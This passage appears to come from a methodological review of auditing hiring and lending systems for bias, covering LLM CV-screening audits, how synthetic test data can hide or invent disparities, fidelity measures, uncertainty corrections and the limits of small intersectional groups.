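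The researchers also asked models to compare equally qualified candidates from different groups, where the right answer was to decline to choose. Most models chose someone in more than 10% of cases. When the CVs stated race and gender openly, models wrongly preferred white men 14% of the time and other groups 24% of the time on average. When the models had to choose, they generally selected white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. When they could decline, they still chose women more often than men and Black candidates more often than white ones. These results broadly agree with what Gao and colleagues found for newer models, despite the different design.

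On CVs based on real ones from a Reddit forum, the models' share of correct choices was 9 percentage points lower on average, so results from generated CVs are probably optimistic. The candidate meant to be better may not always be better, either. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same method to write 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India and asked 15 experts to compare some of the pairs. The experts agreed with the intended order in 79.6% of 186 judgements. An auditor using this method should have recruiters check a sample of the pairs before counting a model's disagreement as an error.

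### Why the audits disagree

Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant link between scores and surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes, and little or no bias in a parallel test with American surnames. Only one of their four models, GPT-OSS-120B, was also in Gao and colleagues' audit, where it showed no clear racial gap, and they mainly used scores out of 100. Their results therefore don't contradict the gaps Gao and colleagues found in other models. Individual scores could still differ a lot between names. One model gave the same weakened IT CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, though it had given the version with full qualifications 85 under both names. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and they also found differences in the opposite direction.

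Their study also shows how much it matters whether a model is asked for a score or a yes-or-no answer. When they removed three required qualifications from a CV, MiniMax-M3's score fell for 13 of the 14 jobs, but its yes-or-no recommendation became less favourable for only 5. If removing three qualifications often has no effect on a yes-or-no answer, changing a name may well have none either. An audit that records only yes or no, as Gao and colleagues' does, could therefore miss an effect that scores would reveal.

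When a model compares two CVs side by side, their order can affect its choice. All four models chose the stronger CV more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. An auditor who always put the CV with the white-sounding name first could mistake this effect for racial bias. Castleman and colleagues avoided the problem by randomising the order.

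Nghiem and colleagues found two kinds of bias, depending on what the model read. They had four models summarise CVs under names from eight combinations of race and gender, producing nearly a million summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences and one on how well the applicant suited the job. Two models then scored the applicants from 1 to 10, using the CV, the whole summary or only its last sentence.

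When the models scored the CVs directly, some groups consistently did better than others. When they scored only the last sentence, the groups' averages were almost the same, but the same applicant's score varied more from name to name, which a comparison of group averages would miss. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of applicants whose scores differed by two points or more across the eight names rose from 5.4% to 14.0%.

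The change of name was only partly responsible for the differences in wording. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly changed the wording of the last sentence, running the model again with the same name also changed it greatly. An auditor should therefore run every CV at least twice under each name, because otherwise she can't separate the effect of the name from the model's ordinary inconsistency.

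### An audit that nearly everything passes

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, present an automated audit of systems that rank applicants. They intend it as an example and do not claim to describe a system in use. A language model first writes CVs without personal characteristics, then adds characteristics to each while keeping the qualifications the same. This separation is sensible because a model that wrote each version from scratch might also change the applicant's skills. The example covers five jobs, with 100 candidates for each job and ten versions of each candidate. Of 90 results, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed.

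This is less reassuring than it sounds, because each version is ranked only against other CVs with the same characteristics. If a system deducted ten points from every disabled applicant, their order would not change, the same people would fill the top ten places, and the ranking tests would not detect the deduction. The audit also compares average scores, which would reveal it. In the example, these averages changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

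Even if a version had failed, it would have been hard to say why. One version is an older, disabled man who speaks French and Arabic, while the neutral version is a young, non-disabled man who speaks only French. Four of the nine measures depend on who is qualified, but in this example a candidate's number in the list determined who counted as qualified, regardless of the CV. Nine of the 90 results compare the neutral version with itself. An auditor could fix these problems by changing one characteristic at a time, ranking all the versions together and using the qualifications the language model was told to write.

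### The same facts in different words

Applicants with the same qualifications can describe them differently. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether this affects LLM screeners. They created 102 candidates, with two strong, two borderline and two weak ones for each of 17 occupations. They wrote each CV in a standard form and in four others: with redundant text, as paragraphs instead of bullet points, in more polished prose, and with errors like those software makes when extracting text from a file. An automatic check rejected any version that lost required facts or added relevant skills.

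Six small, openly available models scored each CV separately. The researchers compared every pair of candidates for the same job, first with both CVs in the standard form and then with both in one of the other forms. The result changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B identified the stronger candidate most often, 78% of the time, but 30% of its results still changed with the presentation.

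Some of these changes are minor. A fifth of the original pairs contain equally strong candidates, and a change from a tie to a narrow preference counts as much as a complete reversal. But both CVs in a pair always changed form together. The effect could be larger in practice, where one applicant may pay for professional editing while another does not.

Matched pairs that differ only in name could miss discrimination based on writing style. If immigrants who write in a second language tend to have less polished CVs, a screener that rewards polish will put them at a disadvantage, whatever their names. An auditor can test for this by rewriting the same CV in the styles that different groups use, but needs real CVs to learn what those styles are.

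### A pool that a word count could sort

Generated CVs can also make a screener look better than it is. Mohammadi and colleagues audited a tool that suggests the order in which a hiring committee should read applications. They used a language model to write 300 CVs for a real computer science vacancy, in four tiers of 75, ranging from candidates who met all six of the job's requirements to candidates who met none. The tool seemed to work well, because a committee following its order would have found 95% of the suitable candidates after reading 49% of the CVs, close to the best possible result of 47.5%.

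The researchers then found that the language model had written longer CVs for better candidates. The shortest CV in the top tier had 5,263 characters, and the longest in any other tier had 5,243. Sorting the CVs by length alone therefore put all 75 top-tier candidates first.

They had already checked the CVs' variety by measuring how much text the CVs shared. Overlap was between 9.7% and 20.6% within a tier and at most 6.2% between tiers, so the CVs were not near-copies. But before measuring overlap, they had removed names, institutions, dates and lists of publication venues, which contained most of the information that distinguished the tiers. They say the check therefore couldn't show whether something irrelevant, such as length, gave away a candidate's tier.

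They generated a new set and asked for 700 to 800 words per CV, which reduced the correlation between length and tier from 0.86 to 0.40. But the correlation between tier and the number of times a CV mentioned the conferences and journals named in the advertisement rose from 0.77 to 0.93. Counting those mentions was now enough to sort the CVs by tier almost perfectly. Publications in those venues were one of the criteria for the job, so this clue was relevant, but a hiring committee would want a screener to do more than count them.

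Mohammadi and colleagues recommend ranking the CVs in a generated set by two or three simple features, such as length, before using the set. If ranking by word count does as well as the screener, the set can't show that the screener recognises merit.

A set that is too easy can also hide bias. In the first set, changing the name on a CV changed its score by about 0.6 points out of 100, little more than changing the phone number did. Changing the name moved at most one CV into or out of the top 75. But the set contained exactly 75 outstanding candidates, so probably few CVs scored close enough to the cut-off for a small change to move them across it.

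Suppose a screener deducts two points from every woman and shortlists anyone with at least 70. If all the generated women would otherwise score 90 or 40, the deduction changes no decisions. If real women's scores would otherwise be spread evenly between 60 and 80, a tenth of them lose their place on the shortlist. An auditor should therefore include plenty of borderline candidates, and weight the results when estimating how many real applicants the bias affects.

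## Whether the synthetic set gives the same audit result as real data

Generated applicants can look realistic and still lead an auditor to the wrong verdict. Developers usually check a generator by measuring its fidelity, which is how closely the distribution of its records matches that of real records. But an auditor needs to know whether a fairness figure computed on the synthetic records is close to the one computed on real applicants.

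### The usual measures of fidelity

The most common measure is *total variation distance* (TVD), which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions:

TVD = ½ × Σ |p_real(x) − p_synthetic(x)|

Total variation distance (TVD) is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Developers often report 1 − TVD, so that a higher score is better. *Contingency similarity* is 1 − TVD for a table of two features, usually averaged over all pairs.

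In the earlier example of 100 people in one occupation, the lender approves anyone with high savings, and data fusion puts 25 people in each cell.

| | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high savings | 35% | 25% |
| Group A, low savings | 15% | 25% |
| Group B, high savings | 15% | 25% |
| Group B, low savings | 35% | 25% |

Each feature on its own matches the real data perfectly and scores 1. For the pair, the total variation distance is ½ × 0.40 = 0.20, so the contingency similarity is 0.80. If the file had ten features and the other 44 pairs matched perfectly, the average across all pairs would be 0.996. Yet the impact ratio is 0.43 in the real records and 1.00 in the synthetic ones.

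Developers also train a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones. The best possible classifier is right (1 + TVD)/2 of the time, where the TVD covers all the features together, so here it would be right 60% of the time. Ramineni and colleagues reported an accuracy of 57% to 66% for their fused records, which implies a TVD of at least 0.14 to 0.32. The average TVD for pairs of features was only 0.02 to 0.07, so most of the mismatch was in combinations that the pairwise score doesn't cover.

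They also checked the joint distribution of group a and outcome label y, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D = Σ p_synthetic(a, y) × ln[p_synthetic(a, y) / p_real(a, y)]

The divergence is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit. For group and savings in the table above, it is 0.087. A low divergence can miss a serious error in an audit. On the Adult census data, the baseline set with no links between features had a divergence of only 0.005 for race and income, although its impact ratio for race was off by 0.39. Non-white people make up 14% of the records, and the ratio depends on the features the system uses as well as on the labels.

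### Audit error

*Audit error* is the fairness figure computed on synthetic records minus the same figure computed on real ones. In the savings example, the audit error of the impact ratio is 1.00 − 0.43 = 0.57. Audit error depends on the decision system as well as the records. If the lender ignored savings and approved everyone in the occupation, the same synthetic set would have no audit error.

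High fidelity limits audit error, but only loosely. If the synthetic set has the right number of people in a group, the error in that group's selection rate is at most the TVD for all features together, divided by the group's share of applicants. For a group that makes up 10% of applicants, a TVD of 0.05 allows an error of up to 50 percentage points.

Developers can even remove a disparity on purpose without lowering fidelity much. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) modifies ten generators to produce fairer training data. Its strictest method cuts every route by which a protected attribute can influence the outcome. This changed the TVD for pairs of features by only 0.003 on average. For the two diffusion models trained on Adult, it reduced the average gap in selection rates from 0.159 to 0.025 when classifiers were trained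 on the synthetic records and run on real people's records.

An auditor tests an existing system on the synthetic records, so this was not an audit. But a lender that supplied its own test set could use a similar technique to hide a disparity, and a pairwise fidelity score might not reveal it. Checking the labels would have raised suspicion in this case, because classifiers trained on the altered records did no better than guessing. Golob and colleagues measured the gaps on real people so that a generator couldn't score well by producing a fairer population, but an auditor who has only synthetic records can't do that.

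### An audit that kept only synthetic records

Yuan and Wang tested their proposal that auditors delete the real records and keep a differentially private copy. They used MST, which preserves a tree of pairwise tables, with ε = 1. They split the privacy budget equally between tables of single features and tables of the pairs in the tree. They didn't add any pairs by hand, because they wanted a method that would work on any dataset. They fitted the generator, produced 100 synthetic sets and averaged the results.

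They audited five models published on Kaggle, a website for sharing data and code. Three use the Adult data, one uses the COMPAS data and one uses records of diabetes patients. For each model they compared women with men on six fairness measures, including the *demographic parity gap* (the difference in selection rates). The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Data and model | Parity gap, real | Parity gap, synthetic | Average error, six measures | Average error if every gap were reported as zero |
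|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.193 | 0.011 | 0.078 | 0.092 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.172 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.131 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.087 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

Yuan and Wang conclude that synthetic data is a good approximation for judging fairness, because the average error is below 0.1 for every model. But in the first row, a gap of 19 percentage points in the real data is only one point in the synthetic data. An auditor with only the synthetic data would have cleared both that model and the nearest-neighbours model.

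An average error below 0.1 is also a very easy standard to meet. Many of the real gaps were so small that an auditor who reported every gap as zero, without looking at any data, would have met it for four of the five models. The synthetic data did only slightly better than this.

Yuan and Wang warn that the scores may be inaccurate, especially for measures that compare how often a model's predictions are right for each group. But for two of the three Adult models, the largest error was in the parity gap, the simplest of the six measures.

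Synthetic data can also exaggerate a gap. With the COMPAS data, the difference between the sexes in the model's predictions rose from 0.018 in the real set to 0.083 in the synthetic set among people who reoffended, and from 0.025 to 0.080 among those who didn't. The synthetic gap was nearly the same in both cases, which suggests that the reoffending labels had lost most of their connection to the features the model uses.

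The tree probably explains the missing gaps. Adult's 14 attributes and income label form 105 pairs, and a tree keeps only 14 of them. Suppose the share of people who are married is 40 percentage points higher among men than among women, and the share who work long hours is 30 points higher among married people than among unmarried ones. If the tree connects sex to working hours only through marriage, the synthetic gap in long hours will be 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 points, even if the real gap is 25. Each further step in the chain weakens the link. A model that favours people who work long hours will then seem to treat men and women more equally than it does.

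Yuan and Wang don't report which pairs the tree kept, so this explanation is unconfirmed. It may also be incomplete, because sex, family relationship and income are closely connected in Adult and a tree could preserve much of that connection.

They try to fix this by making the generator preserve the table of protected attribute by outcome. They report that this made the synthetic data more accurate, even on one of the hardest measures for COMPAS. But it doesn't directly restore the link between sex and working hours, so an auditor should also ask for tables of sex by each feature the system probably uses.

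### False precision

The 100 synthetic sets might seem to make Yuan and Wang's results more reliable, but drawing again from the same fitted generator only repeats its errors. The same problem can make a very uncertain result look exact. Suppose the source records include 50 disabled applicants, and the system approves 60% of them. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.136

or about 14 percentage points either way. If the auditor generates 100,000 disabled applicants from those 50, the same formula gives a margin of 0.3 points, although she has no new information about disabled people.

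Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, give a correction for this, which Raab and colleagues first proposed in 2016:

corrected standard error = uncorrected standard error × √(1 + m/n)

Here m is the number of synthetic records and n is the number of source records. With 100,000 synthetic records and 50 real ones, the multiplier is 44.7, which brings the margin back to 13.6 points. With only 50 synthetic records, the corrected margin is 19 points, because a small synthetic sample adds chance variation. Generating a large set is therefore worthwhile, but it can't make the result more certain than the source records allow.

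The correction works only if the generator's errors shrink as quickly as ordinary sampling error when there are more source records, and with neural networks they often don't. Decruyenaere and colleagues treated the 45,222 Adult records as a whole population, drew 200 samples of 5,000 and made a synthetic copy of each. They calculated 95% confidence intervals for the average age, which should contain the true figure about 95% of the time. With Synthpop, a traditional statistical generator, 83.5% of the intervals contained it before the correction and 95% after. With CTGAN, the figures were 12% and 13%. Even Synthpop reached only 87% after the correction when they estimated the effect of age on income. They didn't test diffusion models but expect the same problem.

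*Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024) proposed a correction meant to work with any generator. However, *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) still describes finding a general way to account for this uncertainty as an important open problem.

Whoever holds the source records can estimate the uncertainty in the fairness figure by repeating the whole process. Each time, the holder draws a new sample of the same size from them, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all, then trains a new generator on that sample, produces a large test set and computes the fairness figure. After a few hundred repeats, the middle 95% of the figures give a range that reflects both the limited number of real people and the randomness of training.

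A cheaper option is to train several generators on the same records, as *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) recommends. Comparing their audit results shows how much the result depends on the training run. But every generator learns from the same 50 disabled applicants, so they may all reproduce the same quirks of that small sample.

Repeated training is a problem under differential privacy because each run uses more of the privacy budget. *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) avoids this problem by modelling the noise the generator added to its tables and producing several synthetic sets that reflect it. In its tests, this gave valid confidence intervals, whereas treating the synthetic records as real gave ones that were too narrow. But none of these ranges will reveal an error that every run shares, such as a link between variables that the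 generator always drops.

### Can synthetic records beat a small real sample?

Some evidence suggests that synthetic records can improve on a small real test set. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) trained CTGAN on a real test set and used it to generate extra records for small groups. They estimated a model's accuracy for each group and compared the estimates with results from a much larger real dataset. For groups defined by two features, such as young women, the synthetic records reduced the average error in these estimates from 20.3 to 11.9.

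They also used a generator trained on American cancer patients to predict how models would perform in the UK. They took some features from British patients and generated the rest. Their accuracy estimates were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 26 when they used the American data unaltered.

These results are consistent with the argument about false precision. A generator can learn how income relates to savings from everyone in the file and apply that to a group with only 50 members. This improves the estimate if the relationship is the same in that group, but if it differs, the generator may smooth away the difference the auditor is looking for. Van Breugel and colleagues also measured accuracy within groups, not differences in selection rates, and they warn that the method may fail with only a handful of real records.

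Later tests have given mixed results, and some favour synthetic records. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, divided intensive-care patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. Synthetic patients gave more accurate estimates than small real samples in 72% to 84% of the groups. But the researchers took the "true" results from the same records used to train the generator, and an auditor with only a small sample would not have such a generator.

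The same team then tested chest scans in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026). In groups with fewer than 1,500 real test images, the average error was 0.081 for synthetic images and 0.183 for real ones. In larger groups, real images did better, with an error of 0.070 compared with 0.178 for synthetic ones. The generator's training images were again part of the reference data. The 1,500-image threshold doesn't carry over to job or loan applicants, since that many images came from only about 17 patients on average. The researchers advise recalculating the threshold for each generator.

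The accuracy of error rates estimated from synthetic data can depend heavily on the generator and the dataset. In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested such estimates against true error rates. For a random forest on Adult, records from CTGAN gave an error rate of 18.0%, close to the true 19.7%. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, they gave 21.4% when the true rate was 11.7%. In another test on the bank data, four generators gave estimates from 12.3% to 19.2% for a neural network whose true error rate was 10.5%. Each generator was trained on the large dataset used to calculate the true rate, so an auditor with less data should expect less accurate estimates.

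A small real sample can help correct synthetic results. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes work by Krsteski and colleagues in which estimates from synthetic data alone were biased by 24% to 86%, and a correction based on a small human sample reduced this to below 5%. An auditor can't get the same benefit by simply subtracting the error she observes, because that returns the real sample's estimate with all its uncertainty. If the gap is 4 points in the synthetic set and 10 in her real sample, the error is −6, and subtracting it from 4 gives 10 again.

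### How to validate a synthetic test set

The best time to validate a synthetic set is before anyone deletes the real records. The holder of those records should set aside a random sample, perhaps 30%, and never use it to train a generator. The holder and the auditor should agree on the groups, the fairness measures and the largest acceptable audit error before they see any results.

The holder then trains several kinds of generator on the remaining records. If the resulting synthetic sets give impact ratios of 0.71, 0.74 and 0.88, at least one ratio must be badly wrong. Agreement between the ratios would be weaker evidence that they are right, because all the generators could have failed to reproduce the same relationship between variables.

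To measure the audit error, the holder runs the decision system on both the synthetic records and the real records set aside. If the system isn't available yet, the holder can use several stand-ins, such as a simple rule, a logistic regression and a random forest, and report the largest error. The size of the real sample limits how small an error this test can rule out. With 500 people in each of two groups and selection rates of around 50%, the gap between the groups' selection rates in the real data has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the holder can't confirm that the audit error is below 5 points.

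The holder should also test whether the generator preserves disparities of a known size. This test can start from the method in *Stress-testing Fairness Mitigation Techniques under Distribution Shift using Synthetic Data*, in which Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues made 81 versions of a hospital dataset. They varied the share of white patients and the death rate, each from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points. For each version, they used *iterative proportional fitting*, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table until they add up to the chosen totals, and then drew records at random to fill each cell.

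Iterative proportional fitting preserves the odds ratio between group and outcome. To create a chosen disparity, the holder should therefore set the cells of the group-by-outcome table directly, for example so that 70% of group A and 50% of group B repay. The holder then measures the gap in selection rates on the altered records, trains a generator on them and measures the gap again on its output. If real gaps of 0, 10 and 20 points become 1, 4 and 8, the generator removes more than half of the 10- and 20-point gaps, and an 8-point gap in the audit could correspond to a real gap of 20.

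The auditor should publish her result with a margin that covers both the largest audit error from these tests and the uncertainty from the limited source records. If the synthetic impact ratio is 0.86 and the margin is 0.10, the real ratio could be 0.76, so she can't say the system meets the four-fifths threshold. With the same margin, a system with a ratio of 0.65 would still clearly fail.

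## Errors for small groups

A synthetic set can match the applicants as a whole and still misrepresent a small group badly, because it has little effect on any overall score. Suppose a lender has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and approves everyone with both high income and high savings. Half of each group have high incomes, and half of the people at each income level own their homes. In group A, 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners have high savings. In group B, savings depend on home ownership instead of income, so only 50% of high earners have high savings.

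A generator that lets savings depend on only one other feature will use income, because income is much more strongly linked to savings across the whole file. Of the 500 high earners, 385 (77%) have high savings, and the generator applies that rate to high earners in both groups.

| | Approved, real | Approved, synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 38.5% |
| Group B | 25% | 38.5% |
| Everyone | 38.5% | 38.5% |

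The overall approval rate is exactly right, but the impact ratio rises from 0.63 to 1.00.

### Why one group comes out worse

Andrey and colleagues tested several possible causes on artificial populations with known properties. Each population had 40,000 records and six yes-or-no features, one of which was group membership. They started with ten populations with two groups of equal size. They then shrank one group to 10% of the records, made one of its features depend on three others instead of two, or did both.

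Shrinking the group to 10% was enough to make every method reproduce it less accurately than the majority, even though it still had about 4,000 records.

Even when the groups were the same size, MST nearly always did worse on the group with more complex links between features. MST can only link features in a tree, so collecting more records wouldn't fix this.

A generator that can represent a group may still select a structure that suits the majority, as in the lender example. Without privacy noise, AIM's errors were similar for groups of equal size, even when one group was more complex. When the complex group was also small, the gap in errors was wider than when the groups differed only in size. Training a separate model for each group removed this extra gap, which supports the researchers' explanation that AIM had selected links to fit the majority.

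Privacy noise distorts small counts most, and it can also disrupt the choice of which links between variables to model. At ε = 1, AIM did worse on the more complex group even when both groups were the same size.

One group can be harder to copy than another of the same size and apparently similar make-up. If occupation largely determines income in one group, 1,000 people might fall into 20 cells of 50. If occupation and income are unrelated in another, 1,000 people might fall into 200 cells of 5, which noise damages far more. Sen, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms*, call this dispersal. They compared the four largest combinations of race and sex in an archive of altered US census records and found that methods generally reproduced the more dispersed groups less well, though some methods did about equally well on all four.

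Among Black women, a more dispersed group, MST and a decision-tree method slightly exaggerated the link between high education and high income. Sen and colleagues warn that this could obscure a real disparity. For example, a lender that relied on income would approve too many highly educated Black women in the synthetic set.

### Errors in American census data

Andrey and colleagues then used nearly 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, covering Black and white residents of the five most populous states. The records included about ten white people for each Black person. They trained each generator on 80% of the records, produced 500,000 synthetic ones, and repeated the process with ten different random splits.

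The table gives the average total variation distance for pairs of features within each group, multiplied by 100. "Shared" means one model for everyone, and "separate" means one for each combination of race and sex.

| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1, shared | 2.86 | 3.03 | 8.60 | 8.80 |
| AIM, ε = 1, separate | 2.57 | 2.82 | 8.12 | 8.51 |
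| AIM, ε = 10, shared | 1.95 | 2.12 | 8.22 | 8.10 |
| AIM, ε = 10, separate | 1.41 | 1.40 | 4.44 | 4.59 |
| AIM, no noise, shared | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |
| AIM, no noise, separate | 1.55 | 1.72 | 2.98 | 3.16 |
| MST, ε = 10, shared | 7.57 | 6.96 | 16.05 | 16.34 |
| MST, ε = 10, separate | 4.84 | 5.10 | 7.80 | 7.13 |

With a shared AIM model at ε = 1, the error for Black women was three times that for white men. If a lender's decision depended on one typical pair of features, the selection rate could be off by up to 8.8 percentage points for Black women and 2.9 for white men. If the true rates were 40% for Black women and 50% for white men, the ratio between them would be 0.80, but in the worst case it could appear as low as 0.59 or as high as 1.04. Andrey and colleagues didn't run an audit, so the actual errors could be much smaller.

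Each of the Black groups had roughly 18,000 training records, so they were small only relative to the other groups. Privacy noise wasn't the main problem for the shared models either, because AIM's errors for Black people were even higher without it. Separate models without noise, trained on the same people's records, cut the error for Black men from 12.03 to 2.98, so most of the original error must have come from the shared model's structure. Computing limits may explain part of the improvement, though, because the researchers let the shared model measure up to 48 tables and each of the four separate models up to 40.

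Separate models helped less when privacy was strict. The article describes them as worse than shared models at ε = 1, where AIM's errors fell slightly for pairs of features but rose for larger combinations. For Black women, the error rose from 16.5 to 18.0 for sets of three features and from 28.7 to 31.2 for sets of four. Each separate model draws on data from fewer people, so the noise added for privacy distorts its results more.

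Classifiers trained on the synthetic records showed a similar pattern. The researchers measured how much less likely they were than classifiers trained on real records to rank a high earner above a low earner. For Black women, separate AIM models increased this gap from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points at ε = 1, but reduced it from 1.3 to 0.8 at ε = 10. With MST at ε = 1, separate models increased the gap for Black men from 8.0 to 16.7 points. Whoever holds the real records should therefore try both approaches and compare the errors for each group.

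An overall ranking of generators may not help an auditor choose one for a particular group. *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data* (2024) compared generators on six groups of hospital patients and found that the rankings usually, but not always, resembled the overall one. Developers seldom publish the figures an auditor would need. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) examined seven methods for generating tables and found that developers had evaluated only two for fairness.

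### Groups that grow or disappear

Privacy noise can also change a group's size. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021) showed this with three private generators in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*. PrivBayes made small groups larger, while PATE-GAN, a private generative adversarial network, made them smaller.

PrivBayes inflates small groups because it adds noise to counts and then replaces negative results with zero. Suppose a group has 20 people, one in each of 20 cells, and another 20 cells are empty. If the noise adds or subtracts 10 with equal chance, each occupied cell becomes 11 or 0 and each empty one becomes 10 or 0. On average, the group grows from 20 people to 210, spread almost evenly over all 40 cells. A group with 1,000 people in each of the 40 cells stays at about 40,000.

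The extra people don't in themselves distort the group's selection rate, but their features are now mostly noise.

When the minority sex made up less than 10% of census records or less than 25% of Texas hospital records, PATE-GAN generated almost no records for that sex at nearly every privacy level. It could also create a disparity that was not in the original data. Ganev and colleagues balanced the data so that the outcome was equally common for both sexes, but at ε = 0.1 or below, PATE-GAN's records showed a link between sex and the outcome. An auditor using those records could blame a lender for a disparity that the generator had created.

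Angelozzi and Arcolezi studied whether developers can reduce the unfairness that results from training a decision system on private synthetic records. They applied eight standard fairness methods to models trained on AIM's output and tested the models on real people's records. In almost 21,000 comparisons, the methods reduced the equal opportunity difference by an average of 12 percentage points and the gap in selection rates by 9, but the gap in accuracy between groups grew by 2 points. Methods that adjust a model's decisions after training gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy.

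Models trained on MST data were much less accurate than models trained on real data, even when the privacy guarantee was loose. This fits the census results, where a shared MST model had nearly the same errors at ε = 10 as at ε = 1.

These repairs can help developers, but an auditor shouldn't apply them to her test set, because they could remove the disparity she is trying to measure. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also compared only two groups at a time, so their results don't cover people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

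### How 2,000 applicants become three

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job. Ten percent are Black, half are women, 20% are 55 or over and 15% are disabled, and these characteristics are unrelated. The last column gives the 95% margin of error if the employer selects half of the group.

| Group | Applicants | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 2 points |
| Black applicants | 200 | 7 points |
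| Black women | 100 | 10 points |
| Black women aged 55 or over | 20 | 22 points |
| Disabled Black women aged 55 or over | 3 | too few to calculate |

Five racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and a yes-or-no record of disability make 80 combinations. The average combination has 25 people, but the rarest have far fewer.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate how small a group can be before an audit can no longer detect discrimination against it. If a system refuses 30% of all applicants, the difference for a group of 10 is statistically significant only if the system refuses at least 6 of them. If it refuses half of all applicants, the threshold rises to 9 of the 10.

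Selective jobs are harder to audit. If an employer refuses 90% of applicants, an audit can show that it disadvantaged a group only if the group has about 35 members or more, and with 35 the employer must have refused all of them. If the employer treated the group like everyone else, the chance of refusing all 35 would be 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the usual cut-off in each direction. An audit with 20 Black women aged 55 or over could not show that the employer had disadvantaged them, even if it refused all 20.

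The same shortage affects generators. In the earlier MST example with nine tables, the noise on each count was about 31, but the real data included only three disabled Black women aged 55 or over. The validation test also fails for this group, because the 30% of real records set aside for comparison with the synthetic ones would include only about one of these women.

Synthetic data can retain patterns in larger groups defined by a combination of traits, such as race and sex. *Memisis* (2026) trained six generators on 1,000 psychiatric records and found that a diffusion model preserved Black men's higher rate of schizophrenia misdiagnosis. But it cautions that the Asian and Hispanic groups were small and that their estimates need further checking.

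### Does generating more records help?

It is tempting to solve the problem by generating 10,000 disabled Black women aged 55 or over. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove that this adds no information about the population. Let θ be the true selection rate, X the real sample and S the synthetic records. The likelihood, which measures how well each possible value of θ explains the data, is

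L(θ; X, S) = L(θ; X) × p(S | X)

The generator uses only X, so once X is fixed, the chance of producing any particular S doesn't depend on θ. The second factor therefore multiplies the likelihood of every value of θ by the same amount. Dale and colleagues also prove that someone who receives only the synthetic records can't get more information about θ than the original sample contained.

The proof assumes that the generator was trained only on the auditor's sample. A generator trained on other records could add information, but the auditor would need to know how many relevant people those records cover and whether any of them were already in her sample.

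Van Breugel and colleagues' better estimates for small groups don't contradict the proof. They acknowledge that their generator adds no new information. It applies patterns from the whole file to the small group, which helps only if the group follows those patterns too. They also found that combining the synthetic records with the real ones almost always helped.

Extra synthetic records can be more useful in training. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) show in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* that adding records of under-represented groups can reduce the equal opportunity difference, because the model then gives those groups more weight. But they use real records to decide how many synthetic ones to add.

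### What an auditor can do instead

The most direct remedy is to find more real applicants. If five similar employers each had 20 applicants who were Black women aged 55 or over, pooling them would give 100 and reduce the margin of error from 22 percentage points to 10. The auditor can run all 100 applications through the system she is testing, so the other employers' decisions don't affect the result. However, the result may not apply to the audited employer if its own applicants have different qualifications.

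She can also borrow information from other groups openly, using a statistical model. *A Roadmap for Greater Public Use of Privacy-Sensitive Government Data* (2022) lists several for small groups, including random-effects models. In a simple version,

estimate = [n × group's own rate + k × comparison rate] / (n + k)

where n is the number of people in the group and k controls how much to borrow. If the system selects 30% of 20 people, the comparison rate is 50% and k is 20, the estimate is 40%. This is less erratic than the raw figure, but it halves the apparent disparity. An auditor should report both figures and explain how she chose k.

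Each group also needs its own margin. If tests on real records show errors of up to 3 points for white men and 9 for Black women, a single margin of 3 would understate the possible error for Black women. For small samples, Ferrara and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which uses the counts to simulate many plausible pairs of selection rates and gives the range containing the middle 95% of the gaps between them. They switch to it when fewer than 30 people are selected or refused, either inside or outside the group. An auditor should apply that limit to the real people behind her synthetic records, since she could always pass it by generating more records.

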